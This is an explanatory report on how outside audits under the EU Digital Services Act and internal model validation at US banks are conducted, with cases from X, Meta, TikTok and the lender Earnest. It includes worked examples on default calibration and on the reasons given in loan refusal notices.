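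## Online platforms in the EU: yearly audits with a formal opinion

The largest online platforms in the European Union undergo a yearly audit that ends in a formal opinion on whether they obeyed the Digital Services Act (DSA), whereas a New York bias audit ends in a set of ratios. The DSA regulates how platforms and search engines handle illegal content, advertising, recommendations and the safety of children. Its strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates as very large. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission enforces these rules itself. As Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026), it can open an investigation, issue a preliminary finding of a breach, and then issue a final decision with a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. A company can avoid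 the fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the final decision.

### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the DSA obliges each very large service to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor assesses compliance with the duties in the law's third chapter, which range from providing a point of contact to assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. The audit also covers the company's commitments under codes of conduct. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and later publish the report. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures, and the company responds in an "audit implementation report".

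The Commission set out the details in a delegated regulation that supplements the law. According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, it mainly requires auditors to state the criteria for each duty, analyse the evidence, including evidence about algorithms, and run tests wherever reasonable doubts remain. The evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but Solarova and colleagues point out that neither the law nor the regulation sets a threshold, so auditors have wide discretion over how much is enough. Most auditors work under ISAE 3000 and aim for reasonable assurance.

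For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explains why no conclusion was possible. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one duty therefore gets the same overall result as a platform that fails thirty, whereas accountants would consider whether a problem is contained or pervasive. In the first round, published in late 2024, every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact (2026), a Dutch journal on IT auditing. In the second, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion. Readers therefore learn little from the overall opinion and have to go through the conclusions duty by duty.

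### Control over recommendations

A recommender system chooses and ranks what each user sees. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, Article 27(3) requires it to let users switch between them at any time, directly from where the ranked content appears. Article 38 requires very large services to offer at least one option that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone is like or wants.

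Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors checked the first of these duties in the 2024 reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The accounting firm EY audited all but TikTok. For YouTube, it changed the settings, compared the recommendations before and after, and concluded that the user's choice influenced them. For Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the setting was available and easy to reach. Its reports on those two services are nearly identical.

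KPMG, which audited TikTok, could not establish whether the options had worked throughout the audit period. It wrote that "we could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender systems.

These auditors answered different questions about the same sentence of law. EY's check at Facebook is defensible on the wording of Article 27(3), which is mostly about whether users have a setting and can reach it, but a setting that did nothing would also pass. The YouTube comparison showed that the setting had an effect on the day of the test, although EY did not report how large it was. KPMG asked about operating effectiveness over the whole period, so it needed a record of what changed and when, or test results from each version. If an update in February had disabled the setting and another in April had repaired it, a test in May would have missed the fault.

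According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. An accountant would not normally call missing evidence a failure. A reader who sees only the DSA labels could easily mistake the platform with the most candid auditor for the worst one.

Holznagel gives an example of what a brief check can miss. Campaign groups had complained that the option without profiling on Facebook and Instagram was "non-sticky", meaning that the user's choice did not last. EY's reports did not mention this as a problem. An auditor who selected the option, closed the app and opened it again the next day would probably have noticed.

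### "Reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor

Article 28(2) forbids platforms from showing a user advertising based on profiling when they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The law does not define "reasonable certainty". It states that platforms need not process additional personal data to find out who is a minor, which limits what an auditor can demand.

EY stated that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube sorted minors from adults, using several sources of data. Solarova and colleagues found no method or accuracy figures in EY's report, so readers cannot tell how often YouTube mistakes minors for adults.

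Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had stopped showing ads to users it identified as minors. In those audits, "reasonable certainty" meant the age the user had stated. A 13-year-old who signed up as 20 therefore counted as an adult, and no test against that definition could have found a deviation in that case.

KPMG gave no opinion on whether TikTok met Article 28(1), the broader duty to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, because the Commission was already investigating it. As a result, the audit did not examine how TikTok determines users' ages.

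Two firms that audited X, formerly Twitter, a year apart reached different conclusions. In 2024, FTI Consulting gave a negative conclusion on Article 28(1), objecting that X relied on the age users entered and had no strong way to verify it. Its conclusion on the advertising rule was positive with comments, which noted that minors X failed to identify might still see advertisements. A year later, BDO gave positive conclusions on both. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* lists BDO's procedures for Article 28(1). BDO interviewed staff about X's 2023 risk assessment, checked that X removed users under 13 and restricted the advertising shown to users under 18, and tested a selection of items to confirm this. Such tests can show that X acts on the ages it holds, but FTI's objection was that those ages might be false. X may have improved its checks between the two audits, but none of the procedures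 BDO published measures how many of the ages are wrong.

### X and its two auditors

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, three months before FTI began its audit. FTI still assessed the duties under investigation. Its report on X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, covers the year to 23 August 2024 and gives a negative opinion overall. The duties that X failed include the ban on manipulative interface design, the duty to explain how recommendations work, and the rules on assessing and reducing systemic risks.

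One of FTI's reasons was that X had not assessed the risks of each of its recommender systems. Another concerned X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves some borderline posts up but limits how far they spread. X treated the policy only as a safeguard, while FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risks. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X also told FTI of a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. FTI tested some of X's other statements directly. X had said that its tool for reporting illegal content was accessible only within the EU, but FTI found that it was available worldwide. The wider availability was not a breach, but interviews alone would not have revealed it.

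FTI could not gather enough evidence to conclude whether X processed reports of illegal content in a timely and objective manner. It also noted that it had less evidence in some areas because X treated some information as commercially or legally privileged.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. In its implementation report, it cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that FTI's findings would conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. X hired BDO for the next audit.

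BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte. The group advises that auditors should often withhold a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. In its audit covering 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, BDO reached no conclusion on 10 of 75 requirements because of Commission investigations. The 10 included requirements on manipulative design, risk assessment and mitigation, the public archive of advertisements, and researchers' access to data. BDO gave a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 requirements.

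The other 14 requirements applied to events that X said had not happened during the period, so BDO assessed only the design of X's processes for them. One of the 14 is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It seems surprising that no such case arose in ten months on a platform of X's size. If an auditor accepts such a claim without testing it, the audit can fail to test compliance with a duty that applied in many cases.

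BDO labels its overall opinion "'Negative' (Qualified)" but explains that it could not obtain enough evidence to form a conclusion, which accountants call a disclaimer. BDO says the result would have been "positive with comments" without the ten untested requirements. The opinions for both years are therefore labelled "negative", although FTI found breaches and BDO found none.

On 5 December 2025, soon after X published BDO's report, the Commission fined X €120 million in the first decision that a company had broken the DSA. MLex's *X, TikTok see EU decisions after Digital Services Act probes* (2025) gives the grounds as the deceptive design of the blue checkmark, opaque advertising practices, and failure to give researchers access to data. Bellissens's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the Commission based the amount on the gravity,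 duration and impact of the breaches. X is contesting the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States will join the challenge. The investigation into X's handling of systemic risks, where FTI's criticism was most detailed, was still open when the Commission imposed the fine.

Albert interprets the change of auditor as a move to a firm that X could expect to withhold an opinion. The timing supports that interpretation, but no published document shows X's motive, and changing auditors is not improper in itself. Some other EU audit regimes require companies to rotate auditors so that auditor and company do not become too close. Of the 19 services audited in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

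The safeguards for independence did not address this situation. FTI declared that its audit staff had done no work for X in the previous 12 months and would do none in the following 12, and that its fee did not depend on the result. Such rules prevent an auditor from having a stake in a good opinion this year, but they still let a client replace an auditor that gave a bad one. Other firms competing for this work have presumably noticed what happened to FTI. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as possible remedies. Rotation alone would still let the platform choose the next firm, so public funding seems more likely to help, provided that the public body also chooses which auditor each platform gets.

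### Opinions withheld, and what the Commission found

BDO followed a practice already common in the first round. Holznagel counts 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok. The auditors explained that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen, which could contradict their conclusions. BDO added that it had not received documents explaining the Commission's reasons or criteria. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability, since a platform or investor could confront them with a decision that contradicts their opinion.

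Holznagel considers the practice unlawful. Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and confidentiality does not justify skipping the work, because a platform can remove sensitive passages from the published version. EY also stated that Meta had cooperated fully and imposed no limits on the investigated matters. This is the strongest objection to the practice, because an auditor normally disclaims when it cannot get evidence from the organisation it is auditing. Any audit conclusion depends on the evidence available at the time, so the possibility that someone else knows more exists in every audit.

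The results for the same duties show how little the opinions and the Commission's findings overlap.

| Service and duty | Auditor's first-round conclusion | The Commission's later action |
|---|---|---|
| X: manipulative design | Negative (FTI) | Fine, December 2025 |
| X: archive of advertisements | Positive, with comments on two of three paragraphs (FTI) | Fine, December 2025 |
| X: researchers' access to public data | Positive (FTI) | Fine, December 2025 |
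| TikTok: archive of advertisements | None (KPMG) | Binding commitments, December 2025 |
| Facebook and TikTok: researchers' access to public data | None (EY, KPMG) | Preliminary finding of breach, October 2025 |
| Facebook: reporting illegal content and appealing decisions | None on several of the provisions (EY) | Preliminary finding of breach, October 2025; commitments, November 2026 |
| Facebook: assessing and reducing systemic risks | None (EY) | Preliminary finding of breach over scam advertisements, December 2026 |

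The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) contains the October 2025 findings, and EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports how Meta settled part of that case. On scam advertising, the European Commission objects in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments. Meta can still reply to that finding.

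Only X's first audit allows a direct comparison, and there FTI agreed with the Commission on one of three grounds, and only partly. In its summary, FTI criticises X for having no repeatable process to detect manipulative design, while the Commission objected to a particular feature, the checkmark. On the advertising archive, FTI had noticed that the search function was impractical but treated this as a matter for improvement. The Commission may have had other evidence or looked at a different period. Three cases from one auditor are too few to estimate how reliable such opinions are, but the auditors' fear of contradiction is realistic, since the Commission twice contradicted the firm that gave opinions on duties under investigation.

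In the other rows, the auditors withheld their conclusions on the duties where the Commission later found problems, because it was investigating those duties at the time. As a result, hardly anyone can check an auditor's judgement against the regulator's, and an opinion can stay withheld for years if a company appeals.

Several other cases fit the same pattern, although the duties match less closely. Stan reports in *AliExpress fine* (2026) that the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026, the largest DSA penalty up to then, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. KPMG, which audited AliExpress in the first round, had given no conclusion on systemic risk. Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026) concerns the privacy of minors, on which KPMG had also withheld its opinion. The Commission's preliminary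 case against Meta is that it fails to keep young children off its services. EY accepted users' stated ages when it audited a related duty. According to The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law*, the Commission wants platforms to replace self-declared ages with a method harder to get around.

### Benchmarks set by the audited company

Even where auditors gave an opinion, critics doubt that they compared the platform with the law. Much of the DSA relies on words such as "timely", "frequently" and "proportionate", which someone has to define before an auditor can test compliance with them. In the contract for Facebook's audit, EY and Meta agreed that EY would give no legal interpretations. Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. BDO's report likewise makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks.

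According to Holznagel, Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting manifestly illegal content as seven or more infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block limited to certain countries. An auditor can test such thresholds precisely, but a clean result shows only that Facebook kept to its own definitions. If the law requires an answer within 24 hours, a platform that always takes 70 hours breaks the law every time but still passes an audit against the 72-hour definition.

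The auditors' approach can also be defended. Under the delegated regulation, they must draw on information from the platform, including its benchmarks, when they set the criteria. Courts and the Commission have the final say on what the law means, and if each accounting firm developed its own reading, platforms would face different rules depending on whom they hired. Holznagel replies that the regulation can only mean ways of measuring that are compatible with the DSA, because Article 37 requires compliance with the DSA itself, and that some disagreement among auditors would help to settle what the law demands. His argument seems right when a company's definition is clearly too lenient, because an auditor can say that a benchmark is outside the legal limit without knowing exactly where the limit is. Publishing the benchmarks at least lets the Commission and others challenge them.

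Solarova and colleagues found that auditors also differed in how they checked the rule against targeting advertisements with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. EY checked that YouTube offered advertisers no such targeting options, but for Meta, EY pointed to advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked forbidden keywords. None of these checks would detect a system that targets advertisements at people with an illness indirectly, through the videos they watch.

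### Checks that stop at documents

The tests were often limited. To check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content, EY described inspecting "a submission" and its automatic confirmation. If the confirmation is a fixed piece of code, one case may be enough, as with an ordinary automated control. Judging whether staff and algorithms decide on the reports diligently would take many cases. Holznagel notes that under an earlier German law, evaluators sent platforms a substantial number of reports and observed what happened.

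Most auditors examined whether the platform had followed a procedure for assessing systemic risks, not whether it had identified the right ones. Platforms must, for example, assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. According to Albert, the auditor in at least three audits recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, without deciding whether any feature launched that year had needed an assessment. FTI's negative conclusions on X were also largely about procedure.

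EY, KPMG and Deloitte went further in limiting their work on algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY states that it gives no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" because algorithms may not work consistently as intended, which Holznagel considers a reason to test them. EY's conclusions on individual duties still stand, but the disclaimer makes it hard to tell what a positive conclusion about a recommender system covers.

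A platform's own account of its algorithm can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research which found that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who compared these explanations with TikTok's documentation might have found them consistent. The researchers could tell that the explanations were false because they knew the accounts' history.

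### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose using such accounts routinely. In a "sockpuppet" audit, the auditor creates accounts with chosen characteristics, uses software to operate them as a person would, records what the platform shows them and compares the results. The Comptroller's test calls to New York's complaints hotline worked on the same principle. Because the accounts can run for weeks, they could supply evidence from across an audit period, which a single inspection cannot do. They could have helped KPMG with TikTok's settings, but only if they had been running from the start, because a simulated user cannot test a version of the system that is no longer running.

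The paper, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2026, illustrates the idea with the rule on advertising to minors. It describes a test design but reports no results. The auditor would create one group of users aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and countries. Each account would first search for and watch videos on its assigned interest, such as gaming or fitness. It would then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days while software counted advertisements related to that interest. If the minors did not see significantly fewer of these than the adults, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

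That last step has a statistical flaw. Suppose a platform obeys the rule, and 20% of the advertisements its minors see match their interests by chance, against 35% for adults. If each group sees only 40 advertisements, the counts are 8 and 14, and the difference misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the platform profiles minors. With 10,000 advertisements per group, a difference between 35% and 33% would be significant, and a platform that profiled minors almost as much as adults would pass. (Both calculations treat the advertisements as independent, which is generous, because one account's advertisements tend to resemble each other.)

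It would be better to compare simulated minors who have a history of interests with simulated minors who don't, and to show both groups the same videos during the test. If the history changes the advertisements, the platform is probably using it. The auditor would also have to decide beforehand how large a difference must be to matter.

If the simulated teenagers give their true age when they sign up, the test covers only users the platform already knows are minors. To examine "reasonable certainty", the auditor would also need accounts that claim to be adults but behave like 14-year-olds, and someone would have to define that behaviour.

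Solarova and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Each platform needs its own software, and each audit question needs its own scenario. Simulated behaviour is usually simpler than that of real people and covers a small part of what users do. Earlier studies of this kind have proved hard to replicate. The method also cannot show whether a company trained its moderators or kept its documents, so they present it as an addition to conventional audits. Strictly speaking, it is an evaluation of the live system. It produces strong evidence about how the platform treated the test accounts, but an auditor still has to justify extending that evidence to real users.

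### The third round and ChatGPT

Platforms began publishing the third round of reports in late 2026, and some were still missing on 1 December, when Scott and Jahangir reviewed them in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026). Auditors now have more outside criteria. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies compare their own processes with them in the third-round reports. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* adds that the third round brings in the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, so auditors can check signatories' commitments under it.

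FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, after the site again declined to introduce age verification for all visitors. Pornhub argues that such checks would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy, but FTI rejected that reasoning. Unlike X, Pornhub has kept the auditor that criticised it, but an audit opinion cannot force a platform to act, so the outcome depends on the Commission.

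On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brought the number of designated services to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. If ChatGPT's audits follow the timetable of the first designated services, the first audit will cover roughly 2027, and its report will become public in 2028.

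The auditor will first have to decide which parts of ChatGPT the audit covers. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that the 159.1 million monthly users OpenAI declared were users of ChatGPT search. Users can switch between web search and ordinary conversation within one exchange, so search activity would be difficult to separate in the logs. Vermeulen and Lemoine, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission's supervision proceeds.

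ChatGPT's duties would also differ from those of a social network. By their wording, Article 27 on recommender settings and Article 28 on minors apply to online platforms, while the rules on systemic risk and on an option without profiling also apply to very large search engines. The safety of minors would therefore enter ChatGPT's audit mainly through the assessment of systemic risks, the part of the DSA with the fewest settled benchmarks. If the auditor excludes the design, operation and monitoring of algorithmic systems, as EY did, the audit will leave out most of the product. Simulated users may be easier to build for a chatbot than for a video feed, since an auditor can send the same questions every week and store the answers. To connect those answers to what real users saw, the auditor would still need OpenAI's logs and a record of which model version was in use on each date.

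## Bank models in the United States: validation, monitoring and internal audit

US banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, and they do most of the checking themselves, whereas the largest online platforms in the EU have to hire an outside firm. Developers build and test a model. Validators, who need enough independence to criticise the developers' work, examine whether the model suits its purpose. Internal auditors then check whether this work is rigorous and whether staff follow the bank's policies.

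Validation is mainly a kind of evaluation. Internal audit is closer to a compliance audit, except that the auditors work for the bank, and government examiners provide the outside check.

### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing the risks of models. Bankers know it by the Federal Reserve's number, SR 11-7. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis and banks' earlier reliance on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017.

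On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also apply to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies may still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Examiners therefore cannot criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, for instance by never validating its credit model. But if that model led to heavy losses, they could still object that lending on an unvalidated model was unsafe, and the agencies could act if it led the bank to break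 a lending law.

An auditor can hardly use such a text as criteria, because much of it describes only what sound practice "generally" involves. Testable criteria have to come mainly from statutes and the bank's own policy. If the policy requires validators to approve every important model before first use, an auditor can check whether each approval date precedes the date of first use, but if the policy is vague, the bank is harder to fault.

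### Which models the guidance covers

SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules that don't use such theories. A formula that estimates a loan applicant's chance of default is therefore a model, but a rule that rejects everyone without a permanent address probably isn't, even though both can lead to a denied loan.

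The scrutiny a model deserves depends on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose matters because a model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one that does not. For immaterial models, the bank may only need to identify them and watch for signs that they are becoming material.

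The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and it does not discuss fair lending or the explanations banks give rejected applicants. A wrong explanation may cost the bank nothing unless a regulator finds it, so a bank that ranked its models by financial exposure alone could easily overlook the problem. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models in 2026. That guidance was closer to the subject and had an appendix on safety and compliance issues.

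### Effective challenge and internal audit

The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation for others to act on their findings. SR 26-2 does not require a separate validation department because, according to the guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review and not on the bank's organisational structure.

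An internal auditor can test whether the challenge was effective by following objections through to their resolution. If validators raised 12 serious objections during a year and management overrode all of them without giving written reasons, the bank would have very little effective challenge, even if it had many validation reports on file.

SR 26-2 says that internal audit, where it has a role, generally should not duplicate development or validation. An auditor who rebuilt the credit model would give the bank another opinion of it, but nobody would have checked whether the validation process works for the bank's other models.

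An auditor would naturally start with the model inventory, the bank's record of the models it has in use or under development. Under SR 26-2, an effective inventory should hold enough information for the bank to understand its risks, but the guidance does not list what to record. The auditor would first compare the inventory with the systems that make lending decisions, because the bank would not validate a model missing from the inventory. For a sample of models, the auditor could also compare the date of first use with the date of validation. The guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, for instance when there is an urgent business need, if the bank gives closer attention to the model's limitations and sets suitable controls. In those cases the auditor would look for evidence that the controls were in place from the first day of use.

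### What validators examine

Validation under SR 26-2 has three components. Validators assess conceptual soundness by reviewing the model's design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. They might ask why a model built on borrowers in their forties should work for students. When a model's theory is hard to assess, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models.

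Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. The bank sets thresholds for acceptable performance and may need to adjust or rebuild the model if results persistently fall outside them. In ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. This is especially useful for loans because defaults can take years to appear, while a shift in the kind of applicants is visible within weeks.

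Many banks buy models from vendors, who may refuse to reveal the code, data or method. The bank should still validate such a model, monitor it, and document any changes it makes for its own use. It can do outcomes analysis without the code, since it has the scores and sees who repays. Explaining why an applicant was denied credit is harder, because the bank has to know what lowered that applicant's score, and the vendor may be the only one who can tell it.

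### One credit model, two questions

Suppose a bank's scoring model handles 50,000 applications for personal loans in a year. The bank approves 30,000 and refuses 20,000. Once enough time has passed, a validator groups the approved loans by estimated chance of default and compares the estimates with the results:

| Estimated chance of default | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
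| 1% | 15,000 | 150 | 156 |
| 3% | 10,000 | 300 | 290 |
| 6% | 5,000 | 300 | 420 |

To see whether chance could explain the differences, the validator can use the standard deviation of the number of defaults among *n* independent loans that each default with probability *p*:

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

For the riskiest group, the standard deviation is √(5,000 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 17 defaults. The group had 120 more defaults than expected, about seven standard deviations, while the other two groups were within one. A recession hurts many borrowers at once, so defaults aren't fully independent and the true range is wider than the formula implies. Even so, the model probably underestimates the risk of the weakest borrowers, and the bank might recalibrate the model or require a higher score.

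This analysis covers only the 30,000 people who got a loan. The compliance question concerns the other 20,000, who never had a chance to repay or default, so the default figures provide no direct evidence about them.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must give specific reasons, and these must be the principal ones. Suppose the model adds up points for four inputs, and an applicant needs 530 points:

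| Input | This applicant | Maximum | Average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 200 | 210 | 195 |
| Debt relative to income | 120 | 180 | 170 |
| Length of credit history | 100 | 150 | 110 |
| Default rate among former students of the applicant's college | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| Total | 460 | 660 | 535 |

Compared with the maximum score, she lost the most points on her college (80), then on debt (60) and credit history (50). If the bank's system has no reason relating to colleges, her notice might list debt and a short credit history. She could pay off all her debt, raise her score by 60 points to 520, and be refused again.

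The ranking of the reasons depends on the comparison. Measured against the average applicant, she lost 50 points on debt, 20 on her college and 10 on credit history. Her college is one of the two largest factors under either comparison, but a notice that gave only one reason would give a different one under each. The bank therefore has to choose its method in advance, or an auditor cannot say which reason was the principal one.

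When the method is fixed, re-performance works better for a scoring formula than for a chatbot, because the formula gives the same result each time it receives the same inputs. If the bank has kept each applicant's data and the version of the model that scored it, an auditor can recalculate the reasons for every automated refusal and compare them with the notices.

Refusals decided by staff need to be sampled separately. Suppose staff decided 2,000 of the 20,000 refusals and gave a wrong reason in 300 of those, while the automated notices were all correct. The error rate would be 1.5% overall but 15% among staff decisions. A random sample of 59 from all refusals would contain no errors about 41% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% of the time for a sample of 59 from staff decisions alone.

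The default figures would be the same whether or not the notices were accurate. A notice has to state the reason the bank used, even if that reason predicts default poorly.

The remaining part of the compliance check concerns unlawful disparities between groups. An auditor would ask which tests the law or the bank's policy required, whether staff ran them on each version of the model, and what they did about the results. A statistic such as the impact ratio from New York's hiring law could be one of these tests. The audit covers more than the calculation, because failing to act on a worrying result may breach the bank's policy even if staff calculated it correctly.

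### The Earnest settlement

A Massachusetts case shows how these checks can fail in practice. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a July 2025 agreement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. Earnest denies the allegations, and the settlement ended the matter without a trial. The case rests on lending and consumer protection law, not on the guidance for bank models.

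The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes how Earnest produced reasons for refusing applicants. Employees who turned down an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a fixed drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu lacked some educational inputs that could lower an applicant's score, such as the rank of the applicant's school. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. It sometimes produced nothing specific, and an employee who could not see why the scoring model had refused the applicant then had to infer the reason.

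This was a fault in the control's design, because an employee could follow the procedure exactly and still send a false explanation. An auditor who compared the notices with the reasons in Earnest's database could have found a perfect match and missed the error, since both came from the same menu. The auditor would have found it only by comparing the notices with the model's inputs and scores.

Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used as an input the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often a college's former students default on loans. According to the Attorney General, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White applicants. The office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for such effects.

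One of Earnest's policies required written certification to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending policy, but the officer never received any. An internal auditor could have discovered this by asking for the certificates. Another policy required senior approval for exceptions to the model's recommendations, but until 2018 underwriters could override the model at their own discretion. Earnest had no practice of recording these overrides, so an auditor would have had no records to sample.

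Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, before assessing whether they could repay. A fixed rule like this would probably fall outside SR 26-2's definition of a model. A bank that inventoried and validated only what the guidance calls a model could miss the rule.

The settlement therefore requires an inventory of such rules as well as of models, with the dates each was in use. For every application, Earnest must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used that prediction, and the result. It must keep documentation of its lending decisions for four years and have methods to validate each reason on each notice. It must test for fair lending problems every year and identify events, such as a model update, that require an extra test. New York's hiring law does not require these extra tests.

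These records would let an outsider re-perform the decisions, but the settlement does not require an independent auditor. Earnest reviews its own compliance, with outside help if it wants, and reports to the Attorney General. The first report could arrive eleven months after the settlement took effect, and annual reports follow for three years. The Attorney General's office can demand the raw data on Massachusetts customers and check the reports against it.

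### Federal fair lending rules since April 2026

Part of the legal basis for the Earnest case has since changed. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective 21 July. The rule states that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability, which *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer law group NCLC, explains as liability for practices that are neutral on their face but harm a protected group. The rule also removes references to an "effects test", another name for this kind of liability, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups.

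On 27 May two advocacy groups and two companies sued to overturn the rule, arguing that the CFPB exceeded its authority and rushed the rule. The plaintiffs' work includes helping lenders detect bias in credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), so they have a clear business interest in the outcome. Elena Babinecz, a former manager of the CFPB's ECOA rulemaking, told National Mortgage News that the agency had received 64,518 comments and should have taken longer over them (*CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*). The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect. In its summary, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether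 courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the statute.

An auditor reviewing all of 2026 may have to apply different criteria to applications from before and after 21 July. The new rule does not change the duty to give true reasons for a refusal, but whether a bank must test for disparities now depends more on state law and the bank's own policy. In Massachusetts, the Attorney General alleged that each use of the college default rate violated ECOA, and thereby state law. The new rule would weaken that argument. But the office also alleged that the practice was unfair and deceptive under state law directly, and made the same claim about Earnest's failure to test. A lender that stopped testing because the federal rule had changed could still face such a claim in Massachusetts, and would break its own policy if the policy still required the tests.

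### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so a machine-learning credit-scoring model is within its scope. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For these, the bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls.

The guidance can clearly cover one part of a loan decision but not the others. Suppose a language model extracts an income figure from an applicant's bank statements, a conventional model turns it into a score, and another language model writes the refusal letter. Only the scoring model is clearly covered. Its validators should still check the extracted income figures, because the guidance counts the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk. The guidance doesn't address the letter, but ECOA does, and a bank that gives the wrong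 reason in the letter has broken the law whatever software wrote it.

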